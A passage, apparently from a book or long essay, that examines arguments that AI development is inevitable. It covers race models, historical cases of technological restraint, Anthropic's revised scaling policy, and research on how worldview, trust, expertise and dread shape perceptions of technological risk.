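3. Their version will be at least as dangerous as ours.
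4. Our refusal will not change what anyone else does.
5. We can only build or refuse.

People who call a technology inevitable usually state only the premise that someone else will build it. That premise is often plausible, especially when many teams have the money and the skill. But the argument also assumes that someone else would build it just as soon, which needs separate evidence. If a rival would take three years longer, holding back would allow three more years to finish a safeguard.

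A developer's claim that its rivals are more dangerous deserves particular suspicion, because each developer is inclined to believe this of the others. If two companies each think the other is more reckless, at least one is wrong. If a leading developer withdraws, others may well change what they do, since some may have been hurrying only to keep up.

Some philosophers would reject the argument even if every premise were true. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post. Williams objected to moral theories on which George should obviously accept, because they treat George's own actions as no more his concern than the other chemist's. This is an objection to judging actions only by their results. A risk assessor who does judge by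 results still has to compare all the available options.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing options can matter. A company believes that building a powerful technology in a race carries a 7% risk of disaster. If it abstains, it expects a 90% chance that a less careful rival will build the technology, which would carry an 8% risk. It could also try to agree with the rival on a slower, safer programme. It thinks such talks have a 30% chance of success and that an agreement would cut the risk to 1%. If the talks fail, the race continues as before.

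| Option | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 7% | 7.0% |
| Abstain | 0.9 × 8% | 7.2% |
| Try to coordinate | 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 7% | 5.2% |

A determinist analysis leaves out the third row, the option of holding talks. It compares only 7.0% with 7.2%, so the company builds with a clear conscience. Holding talks would have cut the risk by about a quarter, even allowing for the fact that they would probably fail.

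Small errors in the estimates can reverse even the comparison between building and abstaining. Abstaining is safer if the rival's probability of building is below 87.5%, and a company with a product to sell is poorly placed to tell 85% from 90%. Abstaining is also safer if the company is no more careful than its rival, because building would then carry a risk of 8%.

Coordination is not always the better option. The example has only one rival. If there were five, all of them had to agree, and each had an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance of success would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The risk would then be 6.99%, and the talks would hardly be worth holding.

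Poor verification also lets a rival sign the agreement and keep working in secret. Suppose secret work carries a 10% risk. If signatories cheat half the time, the risk under an agreement rises from 1% to 5.5%, and the risk of the option as a whole is 6.55%. If they cheat more than two-thirds of the time, the company would do better to stay in the open race.

A small lead makes failure expensive. The example assumed that failed talks cost nothing, but the company may lose months while it negotiates. If it comes back to a tighter race with a 10% risk, the calculation becomes

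0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%

which is worse than building at once. With a 30% chance of success, talks are worthwhile only if the risk after failure stays below about 9.6%. A developer who rejects coordination on these grounds has made an argument that other people can check. A determinist who never considered it has not.

### Races, real and imagined

The 7% and 8% in the example are fixed, but in a real race each developer's precautions depend on what it expects the others to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success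 at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut has made disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

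s = µ / (en)

The teams choose complete safety if µ, the importance of skill in deciding the race, is larger than the enmity between teams (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). When skill matters that much, a team gains little by cutting precautions. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ at 2 gives these chances of disaster:

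| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. And when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

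These percentages depend on arbitrary scales and are not forecasts. The model also gives no team the choice of staying out, so it assumes what the determinist concludes, that the race will happen. It is useful for showing which changes would make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust, sharing discoveries, and agreeing to take more precautions than teams would under competition alone.

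A false belief that a race is under way can also start one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises deterministic scenarios about AI for neglecting this kind of effect, and cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

The race model shows how the same thing could happen between developers. With µ at 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information about capability should both choose complete safety. But if each wrongly believes that it has four rivals instead of one, each will set its safety at 2/5, and the chance of disaster will be 60%. Watching each other will not correct the mistake, because a team that cuts corners out of fear looks the same as a reckless one.

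Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt one during the war. The scientists' fear was reasonable given what they knew, but the project continued after that fear had faded. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no significant bomb programme, he left, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The Soviet Union greatly enlarged its own small programme after the United States used the bomb in 1945.

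### Technologies that people held back

If dangerous technologies always arrived, the determinist would be right to leave restraint off the list. The record is mixed.

| Technology or practice | Restraint | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliner | Congress ended its funding in 1971 | Boeing never finished a prototype; the European Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 |
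| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries have phased out about 99% of them |
| Human reproductive cloning | Dozens of countries banned it after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists |
| Poison-gas shells | Hague declaration, 1899 | Both sides fired them in the First World War |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | London protocol, 1936 | Germany and the United States both did it in the Second World War |
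| Biological weapons | International treaty, 1972 | The Soviet Union signed, then secretly enlarged its programme |

Restraint held best where people gave up little or could tell whether others were complying. Companies found substitutes for the chemicals that destroy ozone, and Concorde lost so much money that few other airlines wanted it. The weapons treaties that failed either required armies to give up an advantage in the middle of a war or, in the case of biological weapons, had no inspectors to look for cheating.

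Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they do give a large advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Treaties, inspections, alliances and threats all helped limit their spread, and several countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. But these measures did not stop the states that wanted one most, including North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006.

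Some restraints were meant to be temporary, an option that is left out when the only choices considered are "ban" and "build". In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Relatively few laboratories could do these experiments, and their scientists mostly knew each other. Laboratories observed the pause until the following February, when scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on precautions, and then the work resumed.

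Any count of how often people have stopped a dangerous technology is likely to make such technologies look more inevitable than they are, because hardly anyone remembers the ones that never arrived. Suppose inventors had 100 dangerous ideas and people stopped 40 of them. If historians know about all 60 that went ahead but only five of those that were stopped, restraint will seem to have worked in 5 cases out of 65, or about 8%, when the true figure is 40%.

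Supporters of restraint can also miscount, by overcounting its successes. Many technologies disappeared because they were expensive or did not work, and people can easily credit a law with stopping something that nobody would have bought. A fair comparison for frontier AI would use technologies that promised large commercial and military gains to several rivals at once. Those are the hardest to restrain, which suggests that coordination has a low but nonzero chance of success.

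### The Senate hearings on AI

A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee discussed these options in six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) grouped short passages from the 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses into themes. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

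Witnesses and senators described inevitability in the same terms. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told the subcommittee that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people could get used to it, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that both alternatives end with the system in use, leaving only the question of how and when.

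Belief in inevitability most clearly affected the proposal for a pause. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Two signatories, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the second hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged there that some experts wanted a pause, but said "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcers. He thus predicted what companies would do instead of assessing whether Congress should make them stop.

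Blumenthal's belief in inevitability seems to have kept him from considering a pause, but not other kinds of regulation. Within weeks of the hearing, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for powerful AI models, which would have shaped their development considerably. Leach therefore goes too far in concluding that the belief kept Blumenthal from considering any legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI.

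The study also cannot show how common these beliefs were. Leach quotes passages chosen as representative but does not count the statements under each theme or mention a second person checking the coding. The search began from theories about how industry shapes other people's understanding, which makes supporting passages easier to find than contrary ones. The paper's figure of ten industry representatives among sixteen participants is also unreliable, because its appendix lists 21 witnesses.

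Leach points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also warned that heavy regulation could hold it back. Both claims can be true only if they are about different things. Perhaps AI will be developed somewhere whatever America does, while American rules determine which country leads. But this would still mean that rules can slow the companies they cover. The remaining question is whether other countries would accept similar rules, which is a matter of coordination.

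### Anthropic's pledge to halt

Anthropic, a leading AI company, faced the same choice about its own models. In its 2023 safety policy, it committed not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would halt if it could not build those safeguards in time. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", since catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

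Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

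This is a replaceability argument, and it depends on the same premises about rivals. But the company still treats coordination as an option, so this is not full determinism. The policy sets out what the whole industry should do. Under it, Anthropic will delay its own work if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all the competitors at the frontier have good safeguards, in which case it will wait until it can match them. Both conditions require evidence that a company in a close race will rarely have, so the policy restrains Anthropic least when the race model predicts the most danger.

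The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. They also report that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a costly halt under the old rules, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. They disliked the change at first, but came to think it better to admit the constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not have honoured.

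They also give the best reason for regretting it. A halt by a leading company would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, and might have moved governments or competitors to act. This is a challenge to the premise that refusing changes nothing, and the earlier example shows how little it takes to matter. Suppose that abstaining has some chance h of prompting an agreement that cuts the risk to 1%, and otherwise leaves it at 7.2%. Abstaining is then safer than building whenever

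h × 1% + (1 − h) × 7.2% < 7%

which is true if h is above about 3.2%. With a wider gap between the careful developer and its rivals the required chance would be higher, and nobody knows the real figures. But an analysis that assumes a halt would influence no one has set h to zero without saying so.

Short halts are evidently possible. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. A two-week halt reduces a company's lead only slightly, so this is weak evidence about a halt that might last a year. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, described in the same outlet the form the replaceability argument had taken inside the company. He said, in effect, that people there understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly,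 so they had to build the technology themselves.

If no company can solve the problem alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all of them. In its account of the February change, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pressing harder for strong regulation. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the calls for a coordinated slowdown.

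## How worldview and trust divide people who have the same facts

A rule that binds every AI developer needs political support, but people who have seen the same evidence often disagree about whether there is a danger. Their views on technological risk tend to follow their views on seemingly unrelated matters, such as whether wealth should be more equal. Researchers have tried to explain this pattern by looking at people's values and whom they trust.

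### The cultural theory of risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that disputes about danger are partly disputes about the ideal society. A group that believes an activity harms everyone has grounds to restrict it and to blame whoever does it. Douglas and Wildavsky therefore expected people to notice the dangers of activities their group condemns and overlook the dangers of activities it depends on.

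In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan explains that the theory classifies ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another, and runs from individualism to communitarianism. "Grid" is how much rank, sex, age or family determines what a person may do, and runs from egalitarianism to hierarchy. The theory predicts that individualists will doubt warnings about pollution or nuclear power, because accepting them would justify limits on commerce. People who favour hierarchy are expected to doubt them too, because the warnings imply that those in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians and communitarians are expected to accept them readily, because they already see industry as a source of inequality and selfishness.

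Douglas and Wildavsky thought people hold their beliefs about risk because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Critics objected that this treats a society as if it had purposes of its own. Kahan and his collaborators instead proposed a psychological process they called cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. People find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is safe than that it is dangerous. Cultural cognition is close to the affect heuristic, but it adds an account of where the good or bad feeling comes from.

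A proposed remedy can clash with a person's values as much as a danger can. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes an experiment in the United States and England in which two groups read the same study of global warming. One group had first read about engineering the climate, and the other had first read a call for tighter limits on emissions. Worldview divided the first group less than the second in their views of the study.

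Testing these claims requires a measure of worldview, and the early measures were poor. In the 1990s Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, used separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. Some people scored high on scales that were supposed to be opposites, and the theory makes no clear prediction about such people. One of Dake's egalitarian statements was that the misuse of scientific and expert knowledge is a very serious problem. Anyone who agrees with that has already expressed a worry about technology, so finding that they also worry about nuclear reactors tells us little about the effect of worldview.

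Kahan's scales give each person a single position on each dimension. Their items cover topics such as welfare, women's rights and whether the government interferes too much in everyday life. The items do not name technologies, but agreeing that regulation is almost always a waste of time comes close to giving an opinion on how to treat risks. The scales are reliable in American samples, but Kahan suspects that they would perform poorly in translation, so the evidence from them is mainly about Americans.

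### The nanotechnology experiment

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test in 2006 because few people had taken sides on it. About 80% of Americans in the experiment had heard little or nothing about it, yet 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009).

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 1,862 American adults online. Everyone read a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 1,500 people read nothing more, and about 350 also read two paragraphs, one on benefits and one on risks, in random order. The paragraph on benefits listed stronger and lighter products, food containers that kill bacteria, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. According to the one on risks, research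 was not conclusive, but some of the materials might harm the environment or people who breathed them in, and invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security.

People then chose one of four answers, from "the risks will greatly outweigh the benefits" (1) to "the benefits will greatly outweigh the risks" (4). The table shows the average answers.

| Worldview | Definition only | With both paragraphs | Difference |
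|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Worldview made almost no difference to the opinions of people who had not read the paragraphs. Reading them left average opinion unchanged but moved people with opposed worldviews apart. Hierarchical individualists went from 0.08 points less favourable than egalitarian communitarians to 0.24 points more favourable.

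That 0.32-point swing is about a tenth of the scale's width, so most people in both camps still gave answers near the middle. The evidence is also weaker than the full sample size suggests. If the four combined worldviews were about equally common, fewer than 100 people of each type read the paragraphs. Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and even then the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level.

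The results went against the popular hope that support for nanotechnology would grow as the public learned more about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology (2009)*, the journal version of the study, calls this the familiarity hypothesis. It was based on earlier polls in which people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. The same correlation appeared among people who read only the definition. Of those already familiar with nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest.

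People familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, private guns, pornography and nuclear power. Learning about nanotechnology cannot have made them less worried about mad cow disease, so something else must have made them both calmer and better informed. Men, educated people and individualists were all more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. Kahan told the Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Nanotechnology* (2008), that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies before others do.

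Balanced information does not reliably create agreement. It is less clear whether better information could, because the two paragraphs contained no measurements and left readers to guess the size of each risk and benefit. People fill such gaps with assumptions about companies and regulators. A trial showing that a particular sunscreen harms the lungs would leave them much less to assume. Kahan and colleagues did not think division was inevitable either, and hoped that people would consider information more openly if communicators framed it to suit several sets of values.

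### White men who see little risk

An older line of research than Kahan's work on worldviews began with sex and race. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,512 Americans, who rated the health risks of 25 hazards including nuclear power, smoking, air travel and radon. White men gave lower average ratings than white women for every hazard. Non-white men and women gave similar ratings, differing significantly from each other only on stress.

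Flynn and colleagues wanted to know which white men accounted for the group's lower average risk rating. They removed white men one at a time, starting with the man whose average rating was lowest, until the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else in the survey. They had to remove 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. These men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and they differed in whom they trusted.

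| Opinion | The 246 white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 63% | 40% |
| Trust government and industry to manage technological risks | 48% | 31% |
| Deny that technological development is destroying nature | 57% | 33% |
| Deny that residents should be able to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50% | 25% |
| Think the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 43% | 31% |

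Researchers call this pattern the white male effect, but the name is a little misleading, because a third of the people whose ratings were this low were not white men. Flynn and colleagues put these 124 people, 101 of them white women, in the comparison group, so the table cannot show whether trust is associated with being a white man or simply with seeing little risk. Comparing the 246 white men with these 124 people would have helped to answer that.

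Biology is an unlikely explanation for the effect because it should separate men from women of every race, although the survey had only 214 non-white respondents and could have missed a moderate difference between the men and women among them. Ignorance of science is also unlikely, because Flynn and colleagues cite research in which female physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technologies than male physical scientists did.

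Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less risk because they create, control and benefit from so much of it. In a later survey of 1,192 Americans, people who felt vulnerable and thought environmental harms were unfairly distributed did tend to see more risk. But differences in income and education cannot fully explain the gap between white men and other people, because it barely shrank when Flynn and colleagues controlled for them, along with political orientation and people's sense of control over their health.

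Some of the disagreement may reflect different experiences. About 65% of non-white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with 45% of white respondents. The interviewers asked about risks to the American public as a whole, but someone who lives beside a refinery has evidence that someone in a clean suburb lacks.

*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* offers an explanation based on identity. If a man owes his standing to industry or authority, he has a motive to reject claims that these are dangerous. He should therefore be calm about some dangers and alarmed about others. Kahan gives the example of a cowboy who dismisses the effect of his cattle on the climate but fears that social deviance will bring disorder. Flynn's data fit this only in part, because white men were less likely than others to see a high risk in every one of the 25 hazards.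 The gap was especially large for suntanning and stress, which have little to do with most men's identity.

In a later national survey, reported in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), Finucane and colleagues found that Asian men judged certain risks similarly to white men. An explanation based on the privileges of white men would also have to account for this similarity.

### Why trust changes what evidence means

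Most people cannot check a reactor's design, so they have to decide whom to believe. Two people who differ in how much they trust the source of an announcement can therefore draw different conclusions from it without either reasoning badly.

Suppose that two neighbours both think there is a 20% chance that a new chemical plant is dangerous. The regulator then announces that it is safe. Both neighbours think the regulator would certainly say so if the plant were safe. One thinks there is a 10% chance that it would also say so if the plant were dangerous, and the other, who remembers an earlier cover-up, puts that chance at 80%. The odds of danger start at 1 to 4, so the rule for revising beliefs gives

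0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, or a 2.4% chance of danger

0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, or a 17% chance of danger

The second neighbour now sees seven times as much risk as the first. Evidence about how often the regulator has been wrong might bring their estimates closer, but repeating the announcement would not.

Trust of this kind is reasonable if it follows the institution's record. It made sense to discount the shuttle managers' next assurance because of the figures they had given, just as it makes sense to believe airlines because of their safety record. Trust becomes a bias when people decide who is reliable by whether they like the conclusion. In an experiment published in 2011, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman described a scientist with impressive credentials and varied only whether he thought a risk, such as global warming, was high or low. People were more likely to accept him as an expert when his position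 suited their worldview. This difference is hard to justify by his record, which was the same in both cases.

Values may also shape people's views of a technology through their feelings about it. Peters and Slovic (1996), in *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions*, found that worldviews and the feelings attached to people's images of nuclear power both predicted support for it. People's images also tended to match their worldviews, as one would expect if values help determine which technologies seem pleasant. However, each predictor improved on the prediction made from the other alone, so feelings do not seem to account for the whole influence of worldview. These findings are correlations, and a person who fears nuclear power for good reasons might come to distrust industry as a result.

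### Worldview, trust and party in opinions of AI

Americans do not divide over AI quite as cultural theory would predict. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community Driving Safety Concerns* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorts 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI in a Pew Research Center survey.

| Group | Share of adults |
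|---|---|
| Concerned pragmatists | 42.8% |
| Extreme alarm | 29.1% |
| Moderate sceptics | 17.5% |
| AI ambivalent | 10.6% |

People in the groups more concerned about AI also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as worse problems where they lived. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for cultural theory, because they think a worldview shapes perceptions of many risks at once. But the theory predicts that people worry selectively. An individualist should dismiss the dangers of industry while taking some other dangers seriously, and it is not obvious why any worldview would make both AI and drunk drivers alarming. Some people may simply be more anxious than others, or more inclined to choose the strongest answer on a questionnaire. When people compared AI with human drivers, their answers depended more on their trust in AI than on their level of concern.

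Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Concern about AI was related to people's experience with ChatGPT, their trust in science, their gender, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. Trust in science here meant something close to techno-optimism, since the questions contrasted believing that science can overcome almost any problem with believing that it replaces old problems with new ones. The link with experience is ambiguous, as it is for familiarity with nanotechnology. Using a chatbot may reassure people, or people who already like AI may be the first to try one.

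Political party does not reliably predict who worries about AI. Rafe and colleagues note that conservatives tended to express more concern about AI in earlier surveys, although conservatives in the nanotechnology experiment became slightly more favourable after reading the balanced text. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But Pew also found that year that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican administration was in office, so part of that gap may reflect trust in the regulators themselves.

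Kahan could answer that his theory does not specify in advance which technologies will divide people, because that depends on what a technology comes to stand for. If people saw AI mainly as a product of big business, he would expect the usual division. If they saw it as a threat to traditional work and family life, hierarchs might worry instead. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers say beforehand what AI stands for and to whom.

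People who agree that AI is risky can still disagree about whether the military should use it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Seeing AI as beneficial was the strongest predictor of support, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The researchers suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. In Europe, support was also higher among people who distrusted Russia.

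### AI experts and the public

Surveys of the public don't show whether people who understand AI better would worry less. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) also asked 119 academic experts to rate the 71 statements from their German survey. The table compares the two groups' average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

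| Rating | Experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Test results from Brauner and colleagues imply that the public's average rating of AI risk was about half a standard deviation higher than the experts'. If ratings follow a normal distribution, about 69% of the public saw more risk in AI than the average expert did. Brauner and colleagues call the differences between the two groups small, but that depends on the measure.

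The experts saw far less risk than the public in self-driving cars (−11 compared with +36), but more in an AI that "knows everything about me" (+74 compared with +61) or "divides society" (+58 compared with +47). Each expert rated only 15 statements, so each expert average comes from about 25 people. The gap on cars is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but the other two gaps could be.

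Experts also seemed to give risk less weight when they judged AI's overall value. Brauner and colleagues fitted one equation to each group:

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

They conclude that experts discount risk more heavily. The coefficients support this, but it does not explain why experts value AI more than the public does. Putting the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the public's equation gives a value of about 0, slightly higher than the experts' own −4. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives −20, the same value the public gave. The difference in average value therefore comes almost entirely from how large each group thinks the risks and benefits are, rather than how it combines them.

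Experts also seem to rely less on a single overall feeling. Their ratings of risk and benefit were less negatively correlated than the public's (−0.30 compared with −0.64), so more of them were willing to call AI both useful and dangerous.

### Who is biased when experts see less risk

Experts know more than the public about how AI systems work and fail. But they also chose the field, perhaps because they already liked it, and many of them depend on it for their income and reputation. Their knowledge alone therefore doesn't show that they are right and the public needs educating.

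A made-up example shows how much choice of career could explain. Suppose that 20% of people are enthusiasts, who rate the risk of AI at 10, and everyone else rates it at 40. The public average is 34. If enthusiasts are six times as likely as others to become AI researchers, they will make up 60% of the field, and its average will be

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22

That is a gap of 12 points, close to the 15 that Brauner and colleagues found, even though nobody in the example has learned anything about AI. Self-selection can also work the other way, since some researchers enter the field because they fear what AI could do.

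Differences in sex and age may explain part of the gap. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51. Men usually report less risk than women, and the comparison did not adjust for sex or age. Brauner and colleagues also used the label "expert" loosely. They found participants through their own contacts and recent publications, and 62 of the 119 described themselves as only well informed or as having basic knowledge.

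The wording of the question also matters. The analysis used ratings of the risk "for yourself personally", and an AI researcher may be right to think that AI threatens her less than it threatens a translator. Experts and the public could then disagree without either being wrong. However, people's ratings of the risk to society closely followed their ratings of personal risk, so differences in personal risk probably do not explain the whole gap.

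Separating the explanations would take different evidence for each.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts know more | Check both groups' forecasts against events | Experts' probabilities match the outcomes better |
| Experts already liked AI | Survey students before they choose a subject, and again after they train | Future specialists see less risk from the start |
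| Experts gain from AI | Compare people with the same training but different stakes, and follow those whose stake changes | People see more risk after they sell their shares or leave the industry |

None of these comparisons is decisive alone. People may leave a company because they have become worried, so their views could change before their interests do. A survey that followed students through their training would show how much their views shifted, but the shift could come from knowledge or from wanting to fit in with colleagues. Randomly offering some people a serious course on AI, then testing both what they learned and what they came to believe, would help show the effect of knowledge. This would be a stronger version of the nanotechnology experiment, with months of teaching instead of two paragraphs.

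The statements in Brauner's survey describe the next ten years, so in the 2030s researchers could check which group better predicted what AI would do. But people rated likelihood on a scale from "will not happen" to "will happen" instead of giving probabilities, which makes a proper test of calibration impossible. Future surveys could easily ask for percentages.

Even if people forecast ordinary questions well, that would be little evidence of how well they forecast rare catastrophes, because too few catastrophes happen to test anyone's estimates. Skill at forecasting also would not settle how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may know better than her neighbours how often a self-driving car will crash, but that gives her no special authority to decide whether they should have to share the road with it.

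## How fear of new technology misjudges risk

An engineer who quotes a self-driving car's crash rate and a neighbour who is afraid of the car may mean different things by "risk". In the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked risk experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a business club to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the experts ranked it 20th.

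The students and League members thought that nuclear power killed few people in an average year, fewer than anything else on the list. But they feared a disastrous year, in which about a quarter of them expected 100,000 deaths or more. Telling them that reactors had so far killed very few people would not have addressed that fear, because they already believed it.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and memory

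Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, reduced people's ratings of many hazards to two main factors. A hazard scores high on dread if people think it uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, invisible, poorly understood by scientists and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power was at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic that his group measured. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths much more closely than the public's did.

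Dread partly reflects sensible concerns. A person can reasonably object more to a danger that others impose on her than to one she chooses, and a disaster that empties a city does more damage than the same number of deaths spread over a continent. Dread becomes an error when it replaces an estimate of how likely the disaster is. Unfamiliarity biases people against new technology in particular, because a new machine is unfamiliar whether or not it is dangerous, while coal smoke is familiar despite having killed people for centuries.

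In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor can have large effects on society. They argued that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the public's response to a hazard. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it led to years of stricter rules and public opposition. Slovic argued that people treat an accident in a poorly understood system as a signal of worse to come. This reasoning can be sound. People learn little new about trains from a crash, but a partial meltdown should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of another, especially if engineers had called it nearly impossible.

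Fear of a technology can mislead when it depends on which examples people remember. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, which Kahneman and Tversky called the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, Americans judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, when diseases actually killed about 15 times as many. A reactor accident is easier to recall because it has a name and a date. Deaths from air pollution are much harder to trace to a particular power station, as Deschenes (2022) points out in *Out of phase*.

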